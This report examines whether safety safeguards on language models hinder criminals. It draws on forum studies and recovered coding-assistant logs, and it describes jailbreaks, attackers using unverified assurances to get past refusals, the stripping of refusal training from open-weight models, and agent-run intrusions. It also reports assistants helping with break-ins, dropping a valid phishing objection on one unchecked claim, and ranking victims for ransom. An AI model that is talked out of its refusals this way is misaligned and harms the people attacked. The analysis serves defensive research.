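# Safety guardrails as an obstacle to criminals who want help from language models

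## What criminals want from language models and what stands in the way

Large language models are programs that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known. Criminals use them too. Nearly all online crime, from romance scams to breaking into company networks and demanding money for the stolen files, involves writing software or messages to victims. The developers of the leading models try to prevent criminal use by training the models to decline harmful requests, running filters while the models are in use, and closing the accounts of people they catch.

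People disagree about how much safety guardrails hinder criminals. In June 2025, Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, wrote in *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* that safety mechanisms "can present a significant obstacle" to criminals. It added that criminals were turning to models without safeguards, models designed by other criminals, and tricks that make a legitimate model comply. Guardrails would hinder criminals little if these alternatives worked equally well, so the claim depends on what criminals want done and on how much worse the alternatives are.

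### The work criminals hand over

A tool that does dull work cheaply appeals to criminals for the same reasons it appeals to legitimate firms. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) treats the criminal underground as a collection of small technology start-ups. Few of these businesses invent anything, and most reuse code, website templates and fraud scripts that already circulate. Dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out often keeps them small.

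Talos came to much the same conclusion in 2025, finding that criminals want mostly the same things from language models as everyone else. It compared the main uses Anthropic had reported for Claude, which were programming, creating content and research, with the features advertised for criminal-built tools, meaning chatbots or services sold to criminals as free of restrictions. Advertisements are weak evidence of actual use, and Talos failed to get a working copy of one advertised product, FraudGPT. Better evidence followed in August 2026, when Talos analysed logs that AI coding assistants had left on their users' computers. Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) sorts the activity into writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and searching for vulnerabilities, the flaws through which an attacker can enter a system.

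Much of the demand is for code. Hughes and colleagues read about 3,200 discussions from late 2022 to the end of 2025 in a Cambridge archive of underground forums, then added a sample running to July 2026. Forum users mostly asked models about things they had previously looked up, such as error messages and standard snippets. One said he or she had spent an hour on ten scripts for collecting email, none of which worked properly, before ChatGPT wrote one that ran the first time. The models mainly saved time for people who could already program. Novices often could not tell which part of the code had broken or what to ask for next.

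In one case in Talos's logs, the operator of a bulk-email business used an AI assistant instead of hiring a developer. The operator understood mail delivery well but was not a programmer, and had the assistant build and maintain the whole sending platform, sometimes telling it only to do everything. But Talos found that a substantial share of the sessions was spent dealing with faults that the assistant's earlier changes had introduced.

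Fraudsters also want text in languages they do not write well. Phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, used to be clumsily worded. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of Chinese-language accounts, apparently serving state intelligence, that drafted phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. The operators asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone and swap in regional terms, yet left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI judged that they valued speed and localisation more than any new means of attack. Organised fraudsters want similar help. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that used ChatGPT to write scam scripts, impersonate people, translate messages and keep victims talking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network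 in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its staff typed some requests to ChatGPT by hand, while an automated chatbot handled others, so the network did not have to pay people to hold every conversation.

On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people used language models more for low-level moneymaking than for hacking. They generated blogs to collect advertising revenue, e-books to sell, and material for fake romantic profiles. These schemes earn very little per item, often a few hundred dollars a week in all, so they make money only at volume. They still took a lot of editing and copying by hand.

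Models also speed up research on targets. The Chinese-language group looked into having DeepSeek, a Chinese model, read web pages and list recipients with content likely to interest each one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude to identify its targets' email and remote-access systems and to gather public information for its phishing lists. A fair part of the best-documented evidence concerns states, and espionage is not ordinary crime, but the tasks overlap almost completely and criminals tend to pick up methods that others have developed.

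A thief who copies a company's files may have millions of them and little idea which are worth money, so sorting them takes a lot of work. The Russian operation used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In March 2026 a forum seller announced a marketplace for stolen corporate data that would use machine learning to remove system files and gather the relevant material, so that buyers could take only the portion they wanted. The security company Sophos recorded the announcement in *AI in the underground* but did not verify that the service works as described.

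Criminals save the most work by using agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and tools. Anthropic found that in most of the cyber operations it described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated attacks directly. In one of them, an intruder whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic assesses such cases by their uplift, or how much more an attacker achieves in speed, scale and depth with a model than without it. It concluded that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed teams and individuals.

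That conclusion rests on cases that Anthropic chose because they were notable, and Anthropic cautions that they are not typical misuse. In the 2026 forum data, Hughes and colleagues found more modest aims, with people mainly wanting agents for maintenance, administration and running bots. Both findings can be right if a few capable groups gain a great deal from agents while most others gain some convenience.

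### The forums in 2026

Sophos researchers watched underground forums through the early months of 2026 and found people who wanted to use language models but were short of money and know-how. Sellers offered shared accounts and brokered API keys, the codes that let a program send requests to a model and charge them to an account. Buyers asked one another for help with setup, sometimes with the most basic steps. From January 2026, Sophos also saw more recruitment of "prompt engineers", who specialize in getting useful work out of a model. The recruiters had previously advertised for coders and for social engineers, who trick victims into giving up access or information.

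Sophos's researchers found some forum members writing openly that AI would take work from people who sell malware and scripts. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), which analysed 163 discussions on 21 forums from January to July 2025, found the same unease. One contributor argued at length that AI could not write good malware, then admitted, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". By mid-2026 there was some basis for this worry. Hughes and colleagues found many forum users reporting lower prices and less freelance work, and others who had finished a project with AI's help but could not make money from it.

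Many criminals remain unimpressed by language models. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and combine software flaws about as well as highly skilled people, some established forum members doubted the claim, while others speculated about what they could do with the model. Sophos had found a lot of similar doubt in 2023, and a year later its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* recorded only a slight shift. The 2026 posts show more trade and experimentation, but they are limited evidence of what criminals can do, because sellers exaggerate, Sophos did not test most of their claims, and the people with the best methods have little reason to describe them in public.

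### The safeguards and where they act

Four measures make it harder for these users to get help from the models, and "safeguards" here means all four. They act at different places, which matters once a developer no longer controls its model.

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, its developer gives it alignment training, which shapes how it behaves. Refusal training is the part that teaches it to decline harmful requests, so that a plain request for a phishing email gets only an apology. The effects of this training are stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and are copied along with them. But anyone who has the parameters can undo refusal training by training the model again. The developer of a closed model never releases the parameters, and people can use the model only through the developer's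 own service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter them.

A guardrail is a check that runs while the model is in use, such as a filter that examines each request or answer. Writers often use the word for safeguards of every kind, which causes confusion because a filter is separate from the model's training and can catch what the training misses. The filter is also part of the service around the model, so someone who runs a copy on a private computer can leave it out.

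Developers can also monitor accounts over a longer period, looking at what an account does over days or weeks and what it has in common with other accounts. OpenAI says its approach "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". It began publishing such cases in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned over malicious cyber activity. A ban usually comes after the model has given some help. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks and attacked more organisations during that time.

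Monitoring may also deter people who are never banned. Experienced forum members warned others that OpenAI and Anthropic watch conversations and cooperate with the police, and one advised treating every new chat as a summons to the police station. Dupont and colleagues found such fears in only 3.2 per cent of the coded material, less often than doubts about whether AI was useful, so it would be wrong to make too much of them. Still, a count of refusals would miss any deterrent effect these fears have.

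Access rules apply before the first request. Under vetted access, a developer reserves a powerful or less restricted model for people whose identity and purpose it has checked, such as security teams. Developers can go further, as Anthropic did when it decided not to release Mythos Preview publicly because of what the model could do. In its September 2026 review, Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, though limited access, the models' other safeguards and undetected attacks could all contribute to such a result. Vetting also makes approved accounts worth stealing. The security company ReliaQuest found a forum seller offering accounts meant for verified security teams, first at $140 and later at up to $600, but could not confirm that the accounts were real.

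Guardrails, monitoring and vetting all depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A downloaded model still has its refusal training, but users can remove it.

### One request, two possible senders

Even with full control, the developer does not know what a user intends. Suppose someone gives a model the address of a server and asks it to test the machine for weaknesses. The sender may look after that server for a dental clinic and want to repair any faults before a thief finds them, or may be the thief. Both would send the same request and want the same answer, a list of out-of-date software and badly chosen settings. They differ in whether the owner agreed to the test, which the request does not show. The model can ask, but it usually cannot check the reply.

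This is a dual-use request, because a defender and an attacker could make it in the same words. Refusing it leaves the clinic's server unrepaired, but granting it may help an attacker. The same problem arises outside security testing. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls in a "gray zone" of requests to translate a text, modify some code or create a website. In OpenAI's cyber cases from 2025, the models refused the openly malicious requests, and the operators got most of their help from innocuous requests, whose results they probably used for harm elsewhere.

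Talos's analysts found it hard to tell authorised testers from attackers posing as them, even with whole logs to read, sometimes covering dozens of sessions. One set of files looked legitimate because it listed exactly which machines were open to testing, and which were not, under a private bug-bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A Portuguese-speaking operator was harder to classify. Spreadsheets and a report bearing a security company's name suggested paid consultancy, but the logs also recorded about 1.9 million password guesses against a website, all unsuccessful. If trained analysts cannot settle the matter afterwards with the full record, a model that must answer within seconds will sometimes refuse authorised testers and sometimes help attackers.

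To tell whether a request is criminal, a developer needs to know who holds the account, what else that person has done and who owns the target. Reading the request more strictly does not reveal these facts, and the developer can gather them only by knowing its users.

### Four ways round and three views

A criminal whom a model has refused has four main options:

- The first is a jailbreak, an input that gets a guarded model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
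- An uncensored model is an open-weight model that never had refusal training or has had it removed, and the criminal can run one privately. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, who made the first systematic study of such models in cybercrime, describe their scale and use as alarming.
- Criminal-built tools save the buyer the trouble of setting anything up, and new ones keep appearing: Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reported on a subscription service that Sophos had found.
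- Stolen or resold accounts give access to the best closed models under somebody else's name, although the refusal training and the guardrails stay in place.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in one operation, so a refusal from one model does not necessarily stop them. Dupont and colleagues describe criminals' choice of tools as a dilemma between capable mainstream tools that restrict their users and criminal tools of uncertain quality.

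There are three competing views of this evidence. The first is that safeguards work well enough to matter. They do not stop everyone, but they slow criminals down and make the models less reliable for them, and most criminals have little time or reliability to spare. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry's claims, concluded that guardrails are "proving both useful and effective" at making things harder for newcomers.

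The second view is that guardrails barely slow anyone. Talos called them a significant obstacle in 2025, but moved close to this view after reading the logs in 2026 and wrote that they "did not provide much protection". Most people in those logs got what they wanted without any sophisticated technique.

Holders of the third view think the dispute over guarded models is irrelevant because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusal training. No filter or ban at OpenAI or Anthropic affects a copy on a private machine. The strength of this argument depends on how good the downloadable models are, and in 2025 several forum users who had tried them complained that they were slow and much weaker than the commercial ones.

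## The view that safeguards hold most criminals back

People who think safeguards work accept that some criminals get past them. They argue that doing so takes enough time and trouble to keep most criminals from using the leading models for openly criminal work, or at least from doing so on a large scale. The main evidence is the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, released in March 2026 and later revised. The University of Edinburgh announced the results in *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, saying that guardrails on the major chatbots were having "significant effects in reducing harm". The study supports this claim well for small-time criminals but much less well for skilled groups.

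### What the researchers read

The Cambridge archive, CrimeBB, holds more than 100 million posts copied from underground forums, according to the university's announcement. The researchers used a small part of it. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept whole threads, meaning an opening post and its replies. After dropping everything from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had 97,895 threads, the latest from December 2025. Some of these threads probably had little to do with AI, since "model" and "prompt" have other uses.

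Two of the researchers then analysed 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from topics that a program had sorted the threads into. A language model selected the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary words and having the AI write it. About a fifth of these were irrelevant. The rest were longer and more detailed than the random threads, but the researchers judged that they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture on their own, because other uses of AI were far more common on the forums. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

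The researchers read enough forum posts to make the study a good guide to what members talk about. But they did not test jailbreaks or watch anyone use a model, so their conclusions about guardrails depend on users' own accounts of their successes and failures.

### Jailbreaks that last a week

Discussion of criminal-built tools declined from early 2024, and forum members turned mostly to jailbreaking mainstream models. Dupont and colleagues found a similar preference in the first half of 2025. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads they read about legal products, while 21 of the 27 criminal-built products came up only once or twice. People who keep returning to a model that refuses their requests presumably have a low opinion of the products that promise not to refuse, and many of the reviews Hughes and colleagues read were negative.

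Early jailbreaks often worked, but Hughes and colleagues found widespread frustration from late 2024, with forum members writing that jailbreaks were increasingly hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. The developer of a closed model can retrain it or adjust its filters, and the fix reaches every user at once. Sharing a jailbreak on a forum also makes it easier for the developer to find. Jailbreaks that people discuss openly may therefore fail soonest, and a criminal who keeps one private could use it for longer.

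Forum members put a lot of effort into getting round safety features. In the material that Dupont and colleagues coded, 12.8 per cent concerned ways to do this, compared with 8.8 per cent on how best to use commercial models for crime. One person offered to pay for a jailbreak for Claude, which members often described as more resistant than DeepSeek, though Dupont and colleagues did not test either model. This effort suggests that refusals get in the way, but members also shared methods for free, which makes it easier for others to get round them.

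The methods had become more elaborate by 2026, which Hughes and colleagues took as a sign that the developers' countermeasures were working fairly well. That seems right for newcomers, who struggle with anything elaborate, but it is less reassuring about skilled users, who may need only one method that works.

A jailbreak stops working only when somebody can update the model. Some forum members therefore moved to open-weight models on their own machines, where an old jailbreak keeps working indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues call these models "frozen in time". However, the models needed powerful hardware, and forum users complained of their slow, weak performance.

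Newcomers had another reason not to bother with jailbreaks. The makers of ready-made scripts often give them away once they become less effective, and a novice can run one without having to fix a model's code. When one member posted a method for disguising malicious software with a model's help, a more experienced member replied that a security analyst would need only an hour a day to deal with such work.

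Newcomers also did not seem to want a chatbot as a teacher. Hughes and colleagues found that people joined these forums for company and belonging as much as for technical knowledge, and some were annoyed by AI-written posts there. This weakens the common fear that jailbroken models will train a new generation of hackers. It also weakens the case for safeguards, because novices who lack the skill or the wish to use a model would get little from it even if it never refused.

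### Why small obstacles matter to small businesses

Hughes and colleagues liken criminals to small start-ups to explain how safeguards can matter even when people regularly get round them. They use a model from *Silicon den*, in which Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) ask what leads a new crime to start, grow and eventually stop growing.

Criminal businesses have almost no outside finance. They cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so they have to pay for new ideas out of their profits. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, one of the model's creators compared this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A small fraud business cannot spend a year on an AI product that may fail, as a legitimate software company can. It has to make money from the product within weeks or go back to what it was doing before.

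Criminals are also short of time. *Crime is boring* describes cybercrime as an industry that hands its tedious maintenance work to badly paid contractors. Hardly any criminals could build a leading language model, so they have to adapt what technology companies and open-source projects produce. The University of Strathclyde, which took part in the forum study, said progress was slow because many criminals lack the specialist skills, time or resources to turn AI into new criminal capabilities.

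The model of Anderson and colleagues has six stages, and safeguards can act at most of them:

| Stage | What it means for a criminal business | What safeguards can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The technology and services that make the crime possible | Vetted access keeps some of the strongest models out of reach, but many capable models are on general sale |
| Barriers to entry | The skill, money and access needed to begin | Refusals turn away people who cannot find or adapt a jailbreak |
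| Pathways to scale | Ways of reaching more victims or customers without much more work | Guardrails interrupt automated requests when a jailbreak stops working |
| Bottlenecks | Work that slows the business as it grows | Bans and expired jailbreaks create repair work that somebody has to do |
| Defenders | People who try to stop the crime, alongside competition from other criminals | Developers watch accounts, close them and can pass information to the police |
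| Saturation | Too many criminals chasing the same victims or customers | Safeguards have little direct effect |

Safeguards probably do most to stop a criminal business from growing. A person can reword a refused request and try again. A program that sends thousands of requests overnight cannot do this as easily, and its jailbreak may fail while the owner is asleep. Hughes and colleagues argue that guardrails help "even where they are fairly easily circumvented", because the added cost prevents large-scale automation from running long enough to become profitable.

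Suppose a one-person scheme brings in $300 a week for 20 hours' work, or $15 an hour. If its jailbreak fails every week and takes ten hours to replace, the owner earns only $10 an hour and may decide the old way was better. The same ten hours would hardly matter to a gang expecting a $300,000 ransom. A safeguard's effect therefore depends on how much money a scheme stands to make as well as on how hard the safeguard is to beat, and many of the AI schemes on these forums earn very little.

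Hughes and colleagues compare safeguards to efforts to shut down criminal services that soon reopen. They argue that repeated disruption makes taking part harder and keeps the services from growing, though people often dismiss it as whack-a-mole. A developer who fixes one jailbreak after another does something similar, with the advantage of owning the service and being able to see how people use it.

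Dupont and colleagues reached a related idea through the theory of the diffusion of innovations, which describes how a new practice spreads from a few enthusiasts to everyone else. Researchers developed the theory largely to help useful things spread, such as farming methods and public health measures. Dupont and colleagues suggest that criminologists should also study "change retardants", which discourage or delay adoption, such as fear of arrest, contradictory information and well-known failures. Jailbreaks that work one week and fail the next would also fit this category. In early 2025, Dupont and colleagues found that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experiment and curiosity, and that only a small core had expertise.

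One objection to the argument from friction is that one skilled person can do the hard work and sell the result to many others. Hughes and colleagues found this happening with fake nude images of real women. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a single picture and $75 for 90. The researchers think such a market suggests that guardrails were working, since customers would not pay for pictures that any chatbot would make for free. They propose tracking the price over time to measure how well the guardrails hold.

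The proposal is sensible, but a dollar is not much of a deterrent. The price shows that guardrails made the images harder to produce, but also that a seller could spread the extra work over so many customers that each paid little for it. Short-lived jailbreaks limit this trade only if the seller depends on a model that somebody else can update.

### What forum talk can miss

Forum posts are an uncertain guide to how criminals use language models, because people with good methods may never mention them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that real gains would leave traces even if the people making them kept quiet. A criminal with a reliable method could earn money and standing by selling it, and others would soon offer guides, adaptations and support, as happened with earlier criminal services. The researchers found an active trade in chatbot accounts, but no serious malware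 for sale with a built-in language model, and no market for AI services that would run a criminal operation's servers.

This is a good reply, but two other findings by Hughes and colleagues weaken it. When people asked for bots that could browse websites in a human-like way, members generally told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, which could already do much of the job, so no market for criminal versions had developed. Hughes and colleagues also saw discussion of AI-written articles peak early and then fall steadily, and thought this might mean that the methods had matured and people no longer needed advice. If so, a lack of discussion about other uses may also be a sign of success.

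The evidence has a bigger gap on skilled groups. The forums in the Cambridge archive are open to anyone, and Hughes and colleagues say these forums give little insight into invitation-only communities or larger operations. Lusthaus (2025, Harvard National Security Journal) describes many cybercriminals as members of organised groups that could be considered firms. His examples include DarkSide, which attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and REvil, which attacked the software company Kaseya the same year. Groups like these can pay for expertise and have much more to gain from getting round a refusal.

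Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap, since their 21 forums included some that admit members only by invitation or after strict vetting. Almost half of the 163 discussions came from XSS and Exploit, Russian-language forums that they count among the elite communities. The researchers rated 31.9 per cent of the discussions as showing high technical expertise. They still found much the same complaints about guardrails and doubts about AI, which suggests that the findings from the open forums apply to at least some experienced criminals.

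Conversations on underground forums do not settle whether safeguards hold most criminals back. Dupont and colleagues warn that even these conversations may contain common knowledge and leave out the most valuable insights. An unknown number of posts, they add, come from undercover security analysts, who have to contribute regularly to be believed. The choice of forum also matters. Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, note that it is still unclear whether all underground marketplaces contribute equally to the overall threat. Some may be little more than places where scammers cheat one another.

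Supporters of this view can fairly answer that the published cases of skilled attackers are also biased. In *A “sophisticated attack”?*, Collier and Clayton (2022) observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, and explain the incentives that lead people to describe very ordinary events this way. Hughes and colleagues make a similar complaint about accounts of AI-assisted crime, which can present a small experiment as a major trend. The forums help correct this bias because they contain the ordinary failures that nobody would put in a press release.

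But Hughes and colleagues write that safeguards "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers", and they limit their main conclusion about guardrails to large-scale use by novices. If a few capable groups cause a large share of the losses, safeguards could hold most criminals back and still prevent only a small part of the damage.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the threads predate 2026, and AI coding tools improved a great deal around the start of that year. The latest version of the study therefore has a separate section on developments from January 2026, which Hughes and colleagues call something of a turning point. From then on, they saw many people in the underground take up Claude for vibe coding, much as legitimate programmers did.

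In the first version, they called coding assistants "small-scale productivity enhancers" and thought AI-assisted coding might well become standard practice in cybercrime. In the latest version, they drop "small-scale" and say they can see AI-assisted coding becoming standard. The tools still helped mainly people with expertise, and there were many more complaints about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain. More people were also pretending to resell access to Claude, so some would-be users lost their money before sending any requests.

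Claude's spread among criminals is a problem for the view that safeguards keep them away from the leading models. But Hughes and colleagues found that criminals overwhelmingly used it for general programming connected with illegal businesses, and much less for code specific to cybercrime. There is little reason for a model to refuse such requests, as with the innocuous ones in OpenAI's cases. Safeguards can therefore make openly malicious work harder while barely affecting this kind of help.

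Other uses that worked before 2026 also needed little or no jailbreaking. The University of Edinburgh reported that criminals had used AI most successfully to hide patterns that security systems look for and to run social media bots for harassment and fraud. It also reported early signs that forum members could manipulate what mainstream chatbots tell other people. Hughes and colleagues give examples of planting posts and videos online so that chatbots will cite them or recommend a product. A filter on harmful requests would not catch this, because the person asking the chatbot a question has done nothing wrong.

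These findings do not rule out a narrower version of the view. People in the 2026 threads still struggled to find jailbreaks, and Hughes and colleagues found no evidence that AI had caused major disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime by the middle of that year. They advise governments and companies not to panic and to keep working on guardrails as one defence among several. They expect this work to make individual misuse harder and large-scale automation less profitable.

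The comparison between closed and open-weight models will probably become outdated first. It draws mainly on discussions from 2024 and 2025, before the strong open-weight models of mid-2026 appeared. Forum members put up with short-lived jailbreaks because the models they could download were so much worse. As that gap narrows, criminals have less reason to keep finding new jailbreaks for closed models, and developers' quick fixes provide less protection.

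Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings may be modest because most ordinary companies had not yet managed to automate whole jobs with agents. They expect new criminal markets to appear once legitimate businesses do this. The agent-run intrusions that Anthropic described in September 2026 suggest that a few capable attackers did not have to wait for such markets.

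## The view that safeguards barely slow criminals down

People who think safeguards barely slow criminals rely mainly on the logs that AI coding assistants leave behind, many of which investigators recovered from attackers in 2026. The logs show models helping with real break-ins, often after refusing at first. They include the user's requests, the model's answers and the commands it carried out, so they are a fuller record than forum posts, which contain only what criminals choose to tell each other about the models.

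In August 2026, Cisco Talos wrote that guardrails gave little protection, drawing on logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It found the same weakness in every model and platform it had seen attackers use. Attackers could often get past the guardrails with simple assurances that nobody verified.

This seems to conflict with the experience of the forum users who spent so much time looking for jailbreaks that worked. The difference may be partly because the two groups wanted different things. A forum member who wants fake nude images or obvious malware is asking for something the model would refuse almost anyone. The operators in the logs mostly wanted help with programming, server administration and security testing, which coding assistants routinely give legitimate customers.

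### Objections that came late or did not last

One operator in the logs was building a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or network offline by flooding it with traffic from many machines. The operator planned to send the traffic from nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which they apparently already controlled. They gave an innocent reason for wanting the tool, and the model asked some questions about the target before starting work. Talos could tell from the operator's later questions that they barely understood the code.

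The model began to resist only after it had delivered the basic tool, probably because so many devices were connecting to it. It kept resisting for a long time while the operator insisted that nothing was wrong. People who think guardrails are useless can cite this case, because the refusal came after the harm was done. But a late refusal can still hurt someone who depends on the model for maintenance. The operator could not repair the tool alone, and every fix now meant another argument with the model. Talos thought the operator might be able to make money from attacks if the model could be made to comply.

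In the bulk-mail operator's case, the model identified the problem early but then reasoned its way out of its objection. The operator wanted to send supposed account updates to tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. One set held 20 million records labelled as shoppers at the online grocer BigBasket. The model pointed out that these people had never signed up for the operator's site and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It maintained its main objection when the operator argued that the mailing was legal.

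Then the operator made a single claim about where the addresses had come from. The model accepted it without evidence and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also supplied an innocent explanation for the names of the datasets, one that the operator had not offered and that contradicted the operator's own descriptions of the data. Talos later found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the same site had harvested its users' address books. The mailing may have been closer to spam than to fraud, but the reversal is worrying because the model had already reached the right answer.

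Some of the other cases are weaker evidence about guardrails than they look. A French-speaking operator used AI to build a system that stole passwords and keys from 54 targets, but Talos recovered only the instruction files, the tools and their output, not the conversations, so nobody can tell whether the model ever refused. In another case, someone installed cryptocurrency miners on other people's machines, but nothing in the surviving conversations connected the AI to the mining tools. Talos wrote that "most actors" could persuade the models, but did not say how many actors it had studied or how often the models refused.

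### Break-ins that went on after a refusal

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, documented a case with much heavier losses. From late December 2025, an attacker used Claude to break into Mexican government systems and copy tax, vehicle and civil registry records. Its *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) counts nine government bodies among the victims. Claude at first refused to carry out the requests in full, but the attacker got past its guardrails within about 40 minutes. The delay hardly mattered, because the break-ins continued for weeks.

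Investigators recovered the record from servers the attacker had controlled. It contained 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands run by AI, about five commands per prompt, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Refusals have to interrupt this kind of work repeatedly to slow it much. Claude still refused occasionally after the campaign was under way, an Anthropic representative said in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

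The companies' accounts of the case appear to conflict. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Gambit found that ChatGPT had given advice on moving through the networks, and Check Point Research reported that an OpenAI model had analysed the stolen data. These statements can all be true if OpenAI's models refused some requests and answered others that looked harmless.

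There is also some doubt about the damage. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit released its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to make the attack sound alarming. These doubts apply more to the number of victims than to the account of the guardrails, since Anthropic confirmed that the attacker had jailbroken Claude.

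In August 2026, Gambit reported on Aur0ra, a new ransomware gang. The gang had left a server open to the internet, exposing 28 chat sessions between its hackers and the coding assistant Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gambit said the assistant had refused a handful of times and that the hackers had nearly always got round the refusals. Raphael Satter, a Reuters journalist who read parts of the logs, identified six of the victims, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a Scottish agency that inspects helicopter landing sites.

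Gambit's director of threat intelligence estimated that the assistant probably made the hackers 30 to 50 per cent faster. This is an analyst's impression, and Satter could not establish how much the assistant had contributed to the break-ins. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, the hackers had given the assistant stolen passwords or another way into each network before it started. Most of its commands failed at first, and while some worked after several corrections, others never did.

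The gang could probably have managed without the assistant. The security company CloudSEK (2026) analysed an exposed directory belonging to an Aur0ra affiliate, one of the hackers who carry out attacks with the gang's software. The affiliate had compromised more than twenty organisations in nine countries between April and July 2026, largely with attack tools that anyone can download. The affiliate used Cursor in the final weeks of the record, mostly for planning. A model that refused every request would have slowed this person down, but most of the organisations would probably have been compromised anyway. The refusals in the logs were weak, but the logs contain no evidence that stronger ones would have prevented much harm.

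### A thousand sessions and ten policy violations

The June 2026 report by the malware researchers at OALABS is harder to dismiss, because the attacker seems to have needed the models much more. An intruder had been using a server owned by an acquaintance of the researchers as a base for attacks. The acquaintance discovered this and copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

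OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* counts only ten policy violations in all those sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex. These are notices that a request has broken the provider's rules. After each block, the attacker reworded the request and carried on. Many of the instructions were vague, and Claude chose the method, wrote the code and checked that it worked. The researchers thought the attacker lacked much of the skill that the agent supplied.

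Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The models often identified this as unlikely to be part of a legitimate test, but the attacker eventually got a list of options anyway, including extortion and selling access to the networks. Claude also ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay, in a report it titled "Goldmine". The logs contained no confirmation that the attacker made any money.

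The earlier requests were dual-use, but a request to price stolen files looks criminal, so the crime was easiest for the models to detect after the files had been taken. A block at that stage could at most have reduced the damage to the 14 companies.

The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and OALABS acknowledged that newer models might have been less willing to help. The models' age cannot be the whole explanation, though. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes how a suspected affiliate of the Gentlemen ransomware group overcame a refusal from the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an unverified claim.

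### Bans that came after the theft

Supporters of safeguards can reply that account monitoring should catch what refusals miss. Anthropic's September 2026 report on suspected ShinyHunters affiliates offers mixed support for this. Anthropic detected the attackers, banned accounts associated with them and warned victims. But it also found that one break-in had gone from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, the attacker started with one developer's stolen token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

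Monitoring that takes days to identify an attacker is too slow to protect victims like these, though it can protect later ones. It can also identify the wrong person. When the affiliates found a victim's API keys for AI services, they switched to using those keys for their attacks, and Anthropic notes that the activity then appears to come from the keys' legitimate owner. Banning that account cuts off the victim, and the attacker can move on to another stolen key.

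The attackers copied more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They used one break-in at a software supplier to reach the data of roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic found that operators in such attacks often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

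### Why an assurance is often enough

Models accept unverified assurances partly because many users who give them are telling the truth. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that he had hoped for "a little bit more protection" from the models. He added that they were "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people whose job is to look for vulnerabilities or test companies' defences.

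OALABS observed that the only difference between an authorised exercise and a ransomware attack is often "who pays for the report". While its researchers were building a program to analyse the attacker's logs, Claude flagged several policy violations. The safeguards let most of the crime through but interrupted people investigating it, which suggests that they responded more to how the requests looked than to what the work was for.

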